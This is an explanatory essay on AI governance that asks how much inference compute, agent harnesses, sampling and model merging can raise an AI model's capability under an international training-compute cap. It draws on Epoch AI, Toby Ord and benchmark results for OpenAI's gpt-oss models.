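# Raising AI capability after training: inference compute, agent harnesses and model merging under a training-compute cap

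## What a training cap leaves developers free to do

A training cap is a legal limit on the computation a developer may use to train an AI model. Training runs above the cap are either banned or require a licence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a full draft treaty built around such a cap, which would prohibit every training run above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. The paper comes from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation that regards superhuman AI as an extinction risk. Another design would let a joint international project continue to train larger models while everyone else stays below the cap. An excluded developer is a firm or group that may not train above the cap.

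Training is only one way to make an AI system more capable, though. Anyone who has a model can let it work longer on each problem, connect it to software tools or combine it with other models. These improvements, which need no new large training run, are post-hoc gains. A cap on training comes close to capping capability if these gains are small, but if they are large, an excluded developer with a modest model could build a system well beyond what the cap's drafters had in mind.

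### Training, inference and how to count them

A large language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure that uses them to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Training sets the parameters. In pre-training, the developer runs trillions of tokens through the model and adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions. Post-training then adapts the model with worked examples and with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a good score. Inference is the use of the finished model to generate tokens in reply to a request, and it leaves the parameters unchanged.

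Training a model and running it both consist of arithmetic, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, and inference compute is the number used to run it on a task. Researchers often use the number of generated tokens as a rough stand-in for inference compute. Because these quantities are so large, researchers compare them in orders of magnitude, each a factor of ten.

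*Estimation*, the method notes of Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, describes two main ways to estimate training compute. One counts the operations needed to train the model. Running a token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which computes how each parameter should change, takes about four more. Training compute is therefore roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, lists such estimates. Qwen3-4B, a Chinese model with 4 billion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, comes out at 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, a little under the MIRI cap. Qwen3-8B, with twice the parameters and the same number of tokens, comes out at 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is over the cap, so it would be illegal to train.

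The other way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of chips by the running time, the chip's peak speed and the share of that speed actually achieved, which is typically 30 to 50 percent in large runs. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 Nvidia H100 data-centre chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP at 50 percent utilisation and low numerical precision.

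### Why agreements would limit compute

Regulators care about capability, and in principle the law could limit it directly. But MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that nobody can know what a model can do until after its training, when a dangerous model would already exist. A developer can calculate training compute before the run begins, and inspectors who monitor the chips can check the figure. Compute also tracks capability fairly well, since with the same algorithms and data, more compute gives a better model.

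Training compute also tracks cost, and almost no one can afford the largest runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. The low ends of those ranges multiply to 3.6 million chip-days, about 300 times what a 10²⁴ FLOP run needs by MIRI's arithmetic. Companies outside the leading group cannot easily match that spending. By Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in a single year as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

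The argument from cost is much weaker at the MIRI cap, since MIRI estimates that a 10²⁴ run costs around a million dollars, which a great many firms can afford. A cap that low holds only if someone monitors the chips, which is why chip monitoring takes up much of the draft treaty. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) likewise focuses on the machinery needed to stop runs above a critical threshold, which it likens to a pause button.

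*Taking control* (2023) had already proposed 10²⁴ as a global limit, to be enforced by a multinational consortium, and described it as about the size of ChatGPT. By August 2025, models near the state of the art used somewhat more training compute than that. The Chinese DeepSeek-V3, for example, used about 3 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues say that their choice of 10²⁴ is a cautious guess, because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take. The draft also sets lower thresholds for monitoring and for the further training of existing models.

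MIRI concedes that compute is only a rough proxy for capability. Better algorithms and data let later models do more with the same training compute, and by one estimate MIRI cites, the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. Unlike post-hoc gains, these improvements benefit a developer only if it trains a new model. The draft treaty's restrictions on research are meant to prevent such improvements. MIRI lists post-hoc gains as a separate limitation, because it is uncertain how compute spent after pre-training affects what a model can do.

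### Two models on either side of the line

In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Both have a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only a fraction of the parameters to process each token. gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active per token, and gpt-oss-20b has 21 billion, of which 3.6 billion are active.

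The cap probably falls between gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. Epoch AI estimates the training compute of gpt-oss-120b at 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost five times the limit. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) gives the larger model nine times the training compute of the smaller, which puts gpt-oss-20b at about 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP, a little over half the limit. Epoch rates its estimate for gpt-oss-120b "Confident", meaning correct to within a factor of three, so that model is almost certainly above the cap. With the same margin of error, the figure for gpt-oss-20b could be as high as 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so that model is likely, but not certain, to be below the cap.

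The two models are useful for comparison because one developer released both on the same day and they differ mainly in size and training compute. The smaller shows roughly what an excluded developer could train for itself with 2025 methods, while the larger is a model it could not lawfully train but could download. Epoch estimates that training GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of the same month, took 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 120 times as much as gpt-oss-20b, although it calls that figure speculative and allows an error of a factor of 31 either way. Epoch lists no figure for most of the stronger closed models released since then.

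Answering a question takes far less compute than training the model. At two operations per active parameter per token, the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, uses about 7 × 10¹³ FLOP to produce an answer of 10,000 tokens, so its training compute would be enough for more than seven billion such answers. Even a thousand times as much inference compute on one hard problem is trivial compared with the training run. However, the developer has to use that compute again for every new problem, while training happens only once.

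### What an excluded developer still has

Under the MIRI draft, an excluded developer may train models below the cap, subject to approval and monitoring for the larger ones. It may also keep using models that existed before the agreement, including those above the cap. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP as of mid-2025, and they accept that nobody can stop people from running weights already in circulation. The developer may own up to 16 H100s, or chips of equal capacity, without monitoring. Larger clusters would have to be in declared, inspected facilities, but the developer could still run existing models there, and customers could access them remotely, as cloud customers do now. Building ordinary software around a model also requires no large training run.

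With those means, the developer can try five broad methods.

The simplest way to raise capability after training is to let a model reason for longer. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced with o1 in late 2024, generate intermediate steps before answering, and users can often set how many tokens the model uses for those steps.

Developers can also spend inference compute on sampling, which means drawing many answers to the same question, or on search, which means exploring many partial answers. They then pick one answer by majority vote or with a verifier, which is a test, proof checker or second model that judges whether an answer is right.

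A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a work loop. With a harness, a model that could otherwise only write a program can also run it, read the error message and try again.

Merging combines the parameters of several models into a single model, for instance by averaging them. It takes very little computation, but the models must usually share an architecture and derive from the same base model.

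Panels and orchestrators keep the models separate. A panel pools the answers of several models, or of several runs of one model. An orchestrator is a model that divides a task, hands the parts to other models and assembles the results.

Developers combine these methods freely. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) describes OpenAI's tests of how dangerous the gpt-oss models could become in hostile hands. OpenAI trained the models further, both on specialised data and in using browsers and terminals, then added scaffolding and took the consensus or the best of several answers. The results therefore combine the effects of the extra training and the post-hoc methods.

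### A fixed level and a moving frontier

Whether these methods defeat a training cap depends on what the cap is for. Suppose a method improves a model as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would, which researchers call a compute-equivalent gain of ten. A model trained at a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would then perform like one trained with 10²⁵. If a dangerous ability, such as competent help with building a biological weapon, first appears in models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, a developer restricted by the cap would now have it, and the quality of other developers' models would hardly matter.

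Now suppose a licensed project applies the same method to a model trained at 10²⁶, so that its system performs like a 10²⁷ model. The excluded developer has passed a fixed level of capability, but it is still a factor of one hundred behind the frontier, the most capable models in existence at the time.

The best-known warning about inference and training caps concerns caps set at a fixed level. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might, with ten thousand times the usual inference compute, perform like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. If so, a threshold anywhere between those figures no longer separates models that could be dangerous from models that could not. That would be a serious problem for a regulator, but it would not by itself bring a weaker developer any closer to a rival who can also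 buy more inference.

The two questions would have the same answer only if the frontier stopped advancing. It could still advance under the MIRI draft, which would halt large training runs for everyone, because the owners of the strongest existing models could keep improving them with the same five methods. MIRI notes that a threshold might be meant to prevent superintelligence, or to prevent any advance past the best models that existed before the agreement. Somebody worried about job losses might prefer the second aim. Gains made after training threaten that aim much sooner, because any real improvement to the best existing model already defeats it.

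A method seldom helps every model equally. A stronger model may make better use of tools and long chains of reasoning, which widens the gap. A weaker one may gain more on an easy test simply because the stronger one already has nearly full marks, so the gap appears to close even though the systems haven't become more alike. Another very common comparison is lopsided because it gives an open model an elaborate harness and many samples per question, while the frontier model answers once. If the open system wins, it has reached the frontier model's single-answer score, but the comparison doesn't show how the frontier model would do with the same help.

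A model could easily pass a check for absolute risk and fail one for marginal risk, or the reverse. OpenAI assessed the two separately in its tests of gpt-oss. On absolute risk, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* reports that the modified models performed below OpenAI's closed model o3, which fell short of the company's "High" danger level. On marginal risk, they were about equal to the best existing open-weight models on biological tests, or slightly better.

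### What each kind of evidence can settle

Theoretical estimates of how much inference compute can substitute for training compute suggest how far a capped model might perform above the level expected from its training. These estimates assume that trends continue beyond the range where they have been measured. Controlled experiments, in which researchers run the same model with and without a method and measure the difference, give firmer evidence. Their results are specific to the tasks and models tested, and they bear on the gap to the frontier only where a frontier model was tested with the same method.

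Firms that combine existing models report what a determined team can achieve with them, but they usually choose the benchmarks and rivals themselves. Comparisons of released models come nearest to answering the second question, since developers on both sides have already used whatever methods they had. However, these comparisons cannot isolate the effect of any one method, and the leading open developers have not been subject to a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI's training-compute figures for open models, such as DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, are mostly between 4 and 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

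Cost calculations indicate whether a developer excluded by the cap could afford to use a working method on one showpiece problem or on a million routine ones. The wording of laws and draft treaties determines whether the developer may use the method at all. Whether a method is allowed is less obvious for merging, which changes the parameters, than for running an unchanged model for longer.

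## Theoretical estimates of how far inference can replace training

The debate about inference and training caps relies on a few estimates of how much of one kind of compute can replace the other, and most of them come from three works. Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson estimated for Epoch AI how much extra inference makes up for less training (*Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference*, 2023). Later that year, Davidson, Denain and colleagues reviewed published methods for improving finished models and expressed each gain as a multiple of training compute (*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*). Toby Ord argued in a February 2025 essay that inference could undermine training thresholds, and revised the argument that October in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*.

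Both 2023 works are based on models from 2023 or earlier, such as GPT-3, PaLM and AlphaCode. Developers were not yet selling language models that reason at length before answering, so the figures mostly describe what a user could add to a model that would otherwise answer immediately.

### Curves of constant capability

A developer whose model reaches a certain score on a test could probably have reached the same score with somewhat less training and more inference, or the other way round. If we plot inference compute against training compute for all such combinations, we get a curve of constant capability.

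The curve is roughly L-shaped. Near the corner, where it slopes, the developer can trade training compute for inference compute or the reverse. On the vertical arm, the model has had so little training that no realistic amount of inference can make up for a further cut in training. On the horizontal arm, inference is already close to its minimum, so extra training reduces it hardly any further.

Repeated sampling shows why the inference compute needed rises steeply as models get weaker. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts will very likely produce a right answer among 300 samples. A weaker model that succeeds once in ten thousand attempts needs a hundred times as many samples for the same chance of success. More samples don't help a model that never succeeds. Imperfect verification also limits the gains, because more samples include more wrong answers that look right.

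Epoch AI writes the exchange as f(T, I) = f(T/x, I·xᶜ), where T is training compute, I is inference compute and f is the output they produce together. The constant c is the number of orders of magnitude of inference that replace one order of magnitude of training. With c at 1.5, for example, a developer who cuts training compute tenfold needs about 32 times as much inference. The formula applies only to the sloping part of the curve, not to its arms.

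The length of that part matters as much as its slope. Villalobos and Atkinson estimated it for several techniques, and Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reprints their results. When answers are hard to check, repeated sampling can save up to 1 order of magnitude of training compute in return for 1.45 orders of magnitude more inference compute. That estimate comes from AlphaCode, DeepMind's 2022 system for programming contests. Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs use to explore possible moves, can trade up to 1.6 orders of magnitude of one for the same amount of the other, although this range shrinks to nothing as a program approaches perfect play. They gave no figure for chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step, because users at that time either had it on or off. As a rule of thumb, they expected each technique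 to save about 1 order of magnitude of training or inference compute in return for somewhat more than 1 of the other.

Developers can trade training compute against inference compute by choosing the model's size before training. With a given amount of training compute, they can train a large model on fewer tokens or a small model on more. Firms with many customers prefer small models because they cost less to run, even though this uses training compute less efficiently. Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that this choice can shift training compute by 1.2 orders of magnitude in exchange for an opposite shift of 0.7 orders of magnitude in inference compute. An excluded developer would want a larger model trained on fewer tokens. Qwen3-4B, which falls just under the MIRI cap, was trained on 9,000 tokens per parameter, whereas the usual rule for getting the best score from a training budget is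 about 20. By that rule, the same compute would train a model of about 85 billion parameters on 1.7 trillion tokens, and generating each token would take about twenty times as much compute. This gain requires a new training run, so it is not post-hoc, but it is available to anyone who trains below a cap and cares more about capability than running costs.

### Tasks with cheap checks

Inference can replace by far the most training on tasks where a machine can check an answer with little compute and a wrong attempt does no harm. Tests can check a program, and a proof checker can check a formal proof, so the developer can keep sampling until an attempt succeeds. For such tasks, Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that 6 orders of magnitude of additional inference compute could replace 3 orders of magnitude of training compute. This two-for-one ratio is worse than the ratio for ordinary sampling,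 but the developer can replace much more training before reaching the limit.

A millionfold increase in inference compute is feasible for a single problem. Generating a million answers of 10,000 tokens each with gpt-oss-20b would take roughly 1/8,000 of the model's training compute.

Villalobos and Atkinson did not expect many economically important tasks to qualify, but they named hacking and chip design as possible exceptions. An attacker with a private copy of a program can test as many break-in attempts as the hardware allows, and only needs one to succeed. Attempts on a live network are different, since a failure may alert the defender. A training-compute cap could therefore limit AI capability in most kinds of work but fail to limit hacking, one of the abilities that worried its drafters.

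Villalobos and Atkinson found that the range over which inference compute can replace training compute grows with the model's training compute, so a stronger model can make good use of more inference than a weaker one. There is therefore no reason to think that the weaker developer benefits more when answers are easy to check.

### Why savings rarely add up

Two techniques that each save an order of magnitude of training compute can save less than a factor of a hundred together, because techniques that work in the same way interfere. Villalobos and Atkinson did find cases in which the savings combined in full, but they regarded these as special. Pruning, which removes parameters that contribute little, and training a small model on extra data both reduce inference compute by making the model smaller, and a model that is already small has less to prune. Long reasoning and repeated sampling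 probably interfere too, since both give a model more chances to recover from a mistake, and extra samples help less when the model has already corrected its mistakes while reasoning.

Techniques combine well if they act on different things. For example, a game-playing program can use a small, heavily trained network and search further ahead. But because a third technique usually adds little, Villalobos and Atkinson put the limit for combinations at 2 to 3 orders of magnitude, except where answers are easy to check.

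DeepMind added six improvements one after another to a one-billion-parameter AlphaCode model. Davidson and colleagues report that, with 1,000 samples per problem, the share of problems it solved rose from 6.7 to 12.2 percent overall, although three of the six additions lowered it slightly. These drops may be noise, but measuring each improvement on its own and adding up the results still could not have predicted the total.

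The remaining gain also depends on how much inference a model already uses. In 2023 Villalobos and Atkinson believed that commercial models sat near the low end of the range, because firms that serve millions of people limit the inference used for each reply. They concluded that extra inference might, on some tasks, improve a model like GPT-4 as much as 2 orders of magnitude more training compute would, which they considered about the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Reasoning models have since achieved some of that gain. A developer who starts with gpt-oss-20b at its highest reasoning setting already has the gain from step-by-step reasoning and cannot count it again.

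### The compute-equivalent gain

Davidson and colleagues converted every improvement into training compute so that they could compare methods across tests, since equal score gains on different tests do not represent equal progress. If a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with a method, C′ is the estimated training compute that a model of the same family would need to reach that score without it. The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is C′/C. In principle, both models should make the best possible use of their training compute.

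One of their examples is a 2021 OpenAI experiment by Cobbe and colleagues. A GPT-3 model with roughly 6 billion parameters wrote 100 solutions to each of 7,500 school mathematics problems, and the researchers trained a copy of the model, called a verifier, to predict which solutions were correct. On new problems, the model again wrote 100 solutions and the verifier chose the one it rated highest. With the verifier, the small model scored higher than a GPT-3 model with 175 billion parameters that had trained on the same problems but had no verifier. Pre-training used 300 billion tokens for both models, so their training compute differed in proportion to their size, by a factor of 26 according to Davidson and colleagues. C′ must therefore be larger than the large model's training compute, which puts the CEG above 26.

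Training the verifier took only about 0.05 percent of the original training compute. However, the system had to generate and rate 100 solutions per question, so each answer took 200 times as much compute as before. Even though it used less compute per token, the small system used nearly eight times as much compute per question as the large model. An increase of 2.3 orders of magnitude in inference compute replaced at least 1.4 orders of magnitude of training compute, which is not far from the rate that Villalobos and Atkinson found for sampling.

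The review contains sixteen such entries. Most of those with a CEG figure are above 5, and several are above 20. The one-time compute required is typically below 1 percent of training compute, while the compute needed to run the model ranges from unchanged to 100 or 200 times higher. The table lists seven entries.

| Method | CEG | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each answer, as a multiple |
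|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompting | above 9 on many tests | none | 10 |
| LATS, an agent that searches over actions and learns from failures | above 10 on a coding test | none | about 80 |
| Verifier that picks one of 100 solutions | above 26 on a mathematics test | about 0.05% | 200 |
| Toolformer, a model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | above 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | about 0.1% | 1 |
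| Further training on a stronger model's explanations | about 10 on a range of tests | about 2.5% | 1 |
| Further training on carefully cleaned scientific text | about 5 in science, above 67 in mathematics | about 10% | 1 |
| InstructGPT, trained on human demonstrations and ratings | above 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language tests | about 0.3% | 1 |

With a CEG of 5 to 20, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would perform like one trained with 5 × 10²⁴ to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The upper figure is about the training compute that Davidson and colleagues assumed for GPT-4. A gain that large would greatly weaken a cap, but there are several reasons to treat the range with caution.

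The gains are specific to a task. Toolformer beat a model with twenty times its training compute on factual questions, yet it showed no significant improvement at translation, even though a translation system was among its tools. More training compute tends to raise a model's performance on nearly everything, so a CEG of 20 on one test does not make a model equivalent to one with twenty times the training compute.

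Davidson and colleagues also ran no experiments. They took results from other papers, usually one per method, and looked for a small model with the enhancement that outscored a larger one without it. This gives a lower bound on the gain. Other weaknesses inflate the estimates. Researchers who invent a method tend to report the tests on which it does best. The comparison for chain-of-thought prompting used PaLM, Google's 2022 language model, whose largest version had too little training data for its size. That made extra training compute look less useful than it is, and when Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with newer models, they found smaller gains.

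A very high CEG may mean only that training does little to raise scores on the test. A 760-million-parameter model with a web browser and a choice among several answers beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, which gives a CEG above 220. But TruthfulQA covers popular misconceptions, and larger GPT-3 models did little better on it than small ones, so almost any useful method would have had a very high CEG. Extrapolation gave the scientific-text method combined with majority voting a CEG of 1.2 million on one mathematics test. Davidson and colleagues call some of these extrapolated values implausible.

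Many of the entries also have little to do with inference. Eleven of the sixteen involve some further training, including those with the highest values. Most of these training runs were tiny, but not all. By the usual formula, Google needed about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train the largest PaLM model, and further training on scientific text took 10 percent of that, or about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP. MIRI's draft would prohibit further training above 10²³ FLOP. The entries without further training, such as chain-of-thought prompting and LATS, better show what inference alone can do. Their lower bounds are around 10, and each answer takes 10 to 80 times more compute.

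Some methods of raising capability after training work less well on small models. Small GPT-3 models learned little from worked examples in the prompt, small versions of Toolformer struggled to use their tools, and chain-of-thought prompting usually helped larger models more. An excluded developer could probably still train a model large enough to benefit from these methods. The PaLM model with 62 billion parameters took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, well below the MIRI cap, and chain-of-thought prompting raised its scores on some mathematics tests more than a ninefold increase in size did. But if later methods also need a minimum model size, a cap could prevent developers from using some of them.

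The CEG compares an enhanced small model with a plain large one, so it does not measure the distance to the frontier. If larger models gain more from a method, as Davidson and colleagues think they often do, the method can widen the gap even with a CEG of 20. The clearest exception in their review is further training on a stronger model's explanations. This can only help models behind the frontier, since the strongest model has no stronger one to learn from, and it depends on access to the stronger model's answers.

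### Ord's argument

Ord started from reports in late 2024 that leading firms were getting only modest gains from much larger pre-training runs. He asked what would happen if training stalled and most new compute went into running finished models. A training cap would legally impose the same situation on every developer barred from larger runs, whether or not those runs would still have improved models.

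In the original essay, published by Forethought, Ord suggested a rule for such a world:

Effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Ord's example of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that performs like one trained with 10²⁷ follows from this rule, since ten thousand times the usual inference gives an exponent of 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. The factor of 0.7 lies within a range of 0.5 to 1, which Ord took from Villalobos and Atkinson and from a 2021 study by Andy Jones of programs that play the board game Hex. With the same increase in inference, the model would perform like one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP if the factor were 0.5, and like one trained with 10²⁸ if it were 1.

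The more doubtful assumption is that the exchange continues that far. By Villalobos and Atkinson's estimates, sampling would stop helping at the equivalent of 10²⁵ FLOP of training if the answers are hard to check. If they are easy to check, ten thousand times the inference would equal 2 orders of magnitude of training and take the model to 10²⁶. Only the most successful combination of techniques would reach 10²⁷. Ord's rate is reasonable, and Ruiloba Portilla found a similar rate in released models in 2026, at about 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference for one of training. But a rate measured over one or two orders of magnitude is weak evidence about the fourth.

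Ord acknowledged that many techniques reach a plateau beyond which more inference does not help, and that someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the usual inference might waste most of it. He expected firms to push these plateaus back quickly, and his main evidence was OpenAI's o3. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, o3 used up to 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, OpenAI's smallest reasoning model, and scored between 76 and 88 percent, while o1-mini stayed below 14. But these are different models, and OpenAI reportedly trained o3 with the help of many runs of o1, so some of the improvement is due to training. The result is good evidence that a developer can build a model that benefits from enormous amounts of inference, but weaker evidence that the owner of an older model can get the same benefit just by giving it more inference.

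The argument also applies more to some tasks than to others. Ord expected inference to help most with tasks that have objectively checkable solutions, require people to reason methodically, or take them a long time. He thought the first danger would come from someone spending a very large amount on a few important tasks. That is a narrower claim than the one about 10²⁷, and I think the evidence from 2023 supports it better.

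In the February essay, Ord warned that inference "threatens to break" the whole approach of training-compute thresholds. He softened this in the October version, writing that inference complicates such thresholds but regulators need not abandon them, because models with a lot of training can also use extra inference and will probably remain the most capable.

Under Ord's rule, the developer of gpt-oss-20b would need about a thousand times the model's usual inference to catch up with GPT-5, which was trained with roughly 120 times as much compute. This assumes that GPT-5 stays at its normal inference setting and that the gains from extra inference do not plateau first.

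By early 2026 the view that both kinds of compute matter had become fairly standard. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) concluded in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, including more compute at inference, but that more compute for initial training also continues to improve models. The gains from longer reasoning were especially large in mathematics, software engineering and science, mostly the kinds of task that Ord had predicted.

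Their conclusion is about the industry as a whole and covers further training as well as inference. Further training can use a very large amount of compute. Ord notes that xAI reportedly spent about as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pre-training, and he puts the amount at around 10²⁶ FLOP. An excluded developer could let its model reason for as long as Grok 4 does, but it could not lawfully do a training run a hundred times the size of the cap to teach the model how to use the time.

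## Experiments on longer reasoning, repeated sampling and search

Since 2024, researchers have directly tested how much a model gains from generating longer reasoning, more answers or a tree of partial answers. Each experiment uses a single model with fixed parameters, rather than a panel of models or a model that keeps training during the task. Most of the experiments use mathematics and programming problems, because a computer can check the answers. Villalobos and Atkinson expected inference to help most on such tasks, so the gains are probably larger than they would be on work that is hard to check.

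### Longer reasoning

A language model does about the same amount of arithmetic for every token, so it does little computation on a hard question if it answers immediately. Writing out intermediate steps lets it do more. Because each new token depends on the text so far, the model can build on earlier steps, try another approach or correct a mistake. It then ends its reasoning with a marker and writes the answer.

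Users normally control the length of a model's reasoning through an effort setting, which the developer has trained the model to follow. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, instead controlled it with an external program. They further trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model, on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by Google's Gemini. The program cut the model's reasoning short by inserting the marker that ends it, and prolonged it by blocking that marker and adding the word "Wait", after which the model often rechecked its work.

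On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, the new model scored 50 percent without intervention and 57 percent with prolonged reasoning, a difference of two problems. The gain flattened by the sixth "Wait", and blocking the marker too often made the model loop repetitively.

The further training made a bigger difference, since the original model had scored only 27 percent. Even a majority vote over 64 of the original model's answers did not match the further-trained model's score. But this training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, the number of chips that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored. By MIRI's arithmetic, that is at most 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or one four-thousandth of the draft's limit on further training. An excluded developer could therefore teach an ordinary open model to reason at length, if the developer had a stronger model's reasoning to train it on.

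### One setting, two sizes of model

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which probably lie on either side of the MIRI cap, have the same three effort settings. The table gives their percentage scores at low and high effort, taken from the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The models had no tools in the first three tests.

| Test | 20b, low | 20b, high | 120b, low | 120b, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
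| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 37.1 | 91.7 | 50.4 | 92.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 56.8 | 71.5 | 67.1 | 80.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 4.2 | 10.9 | 5.2 | 14.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 37.4 | 60.7 | 47.9 | 62.4 |
| Aider Polyglot (code editing) | 16.6 | 34.2 | 24.0 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 40.4 | 42.5 | 53.0 | 57.6 |

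At high effort, the smaller model beats the larger one at low effort on every test except HealthBench. Longer reasoning can therefore outweigh a ninefold difference in training compute, as long as the larger model reasons only briefly. When both use high effort, the larger model leads on all six tests. Its lead shrinks to less than two points on AIME and SWE-bench but grows on Humanity's Last Exam, Aider Polyglot and HealthBench. The narrowing on AIME is weak evidence because both models score close to full marks.

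The smaller model scores higher in a few comparisons that the table omits, such as AIME 2025 with tools at high effort (98.7 against 97.9) and SWE-bench at medium effort (53.2 against 52.6). These differences are under one point and could easily be noise.

Ruiloba Portilla plotted the two models' scores against the number of tokens they generated and found that the larger model scored higher at every budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained 5.15 times as much as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which simulates customer service, the smaller model gained more. The larger model tended to benefit more on harder tests, perhaps because the smaller model can solve easy problems once it has time to work on them. However, each line in the comparison rests on only two points, low and high effort, which cannot show where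 a model stops improving. A ratio of slopes can also be very large simply because the smaller model barely improved.

Other tests of the two gpt-oss models mostly found that higher effort helps, especially on hard questions. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), high effort raised gpt-oss-20b's score from 53.8 to 69.2 percent on the hardest third of the items, but only from 82.5 to 86.3 percent overall. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests, reports that both models improved from medium to high effort. But in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025), gpt-oss-120b did best at medium effort, scoring 0.459, and fell to 0.435 at high effort because it raised more false alarms. The smaller model scored 0.334 at medium effort.

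*Is GPT-OSS Good?* (2025) reports the main contrary result. The smaller model matched or outperformed the larger one, but the models' outputs averaged only about 200 tokens, so the result has little bearing on long reasoning.

Ruiloba Portilla found that the scores of many released models level off beyond some number of tokens, although newer models can usually use more tokens before this happens. To score 70 percent on GPQA Diamond, models with about a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens for the test instead of 111,300. This is a 14-fold increase, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude, slightly less than the 1.4 that Ruiloba Portilla gives as the exchange rate for a tenfold cut in training compute.

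### Repeated sampling

Language models choose each token partly at random, so the same question can produce a different answer every time. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each independent attempt has a 1 percent chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 percent with 100 attempts and 99 percent with 500. Researchers call the average of this chance over all the problems in a test "coverage" or pass@k, where k is the number of attempts.

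The average success rate is not enough to calculate coverage. Suppose a model has a 2 percent chance per attempt of solving each problem in one half of a test, and no chance of solving the others. Its average success rate is 1 percent. If it had that same 1 percent chance on every problem, its coverage after 500 attempts would be 99 percent, but it is actually 50 percent, and more attempts won't raise it.

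Researchers generate n answers to each problem, count the c right ones, and calculate how likely a random choice of k answers is to include a right one. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) gives the usual formula, 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The formula works only up to k = n. If a model fails a problem 250 times, its success rate could be one in a thousand or zero. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) proves more generally that any forecast beyond n attempts depends on an assumption about the problems' difficulty.

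In the best-known experiment, *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues used Llama 3 models to generate up to 10,000 answers per problem on two sets of mathematical word problems, one set of formal proofs and one set of programming contest problems. They also gave DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, another open-weight model, up to 250 attempts at each issue in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults. The model solved 15.9 percent of the issues with one attempt each, and 56 percent with 250 attempts, counting an issue as solved if at least one attempt succeeded. The best system at the time, which combined two closed models, solved 43 percent with a single attempt.

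This result shows that the open model could produce the repairs, but it slightly overstates what a user would get. Brown and colleagues used the benchmark's own tests to identify the successful attempts, whereas a programmer with a new fault usually has no finished set of tests for the repair. The researchers also found that 11.3 percent of the issues had unreliable tests, which sometimes passed and sometimes failed the same program, but results were similar without those issues.

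Very weak models improved the most in relative terms. Google's Gemma-2B solved 0.02 percent of the programming contest problems with one attempt and 7.1 percent with 10,000. The eight models of the Pythia family, which had probably seen less code in training, solved none with as many attempts.

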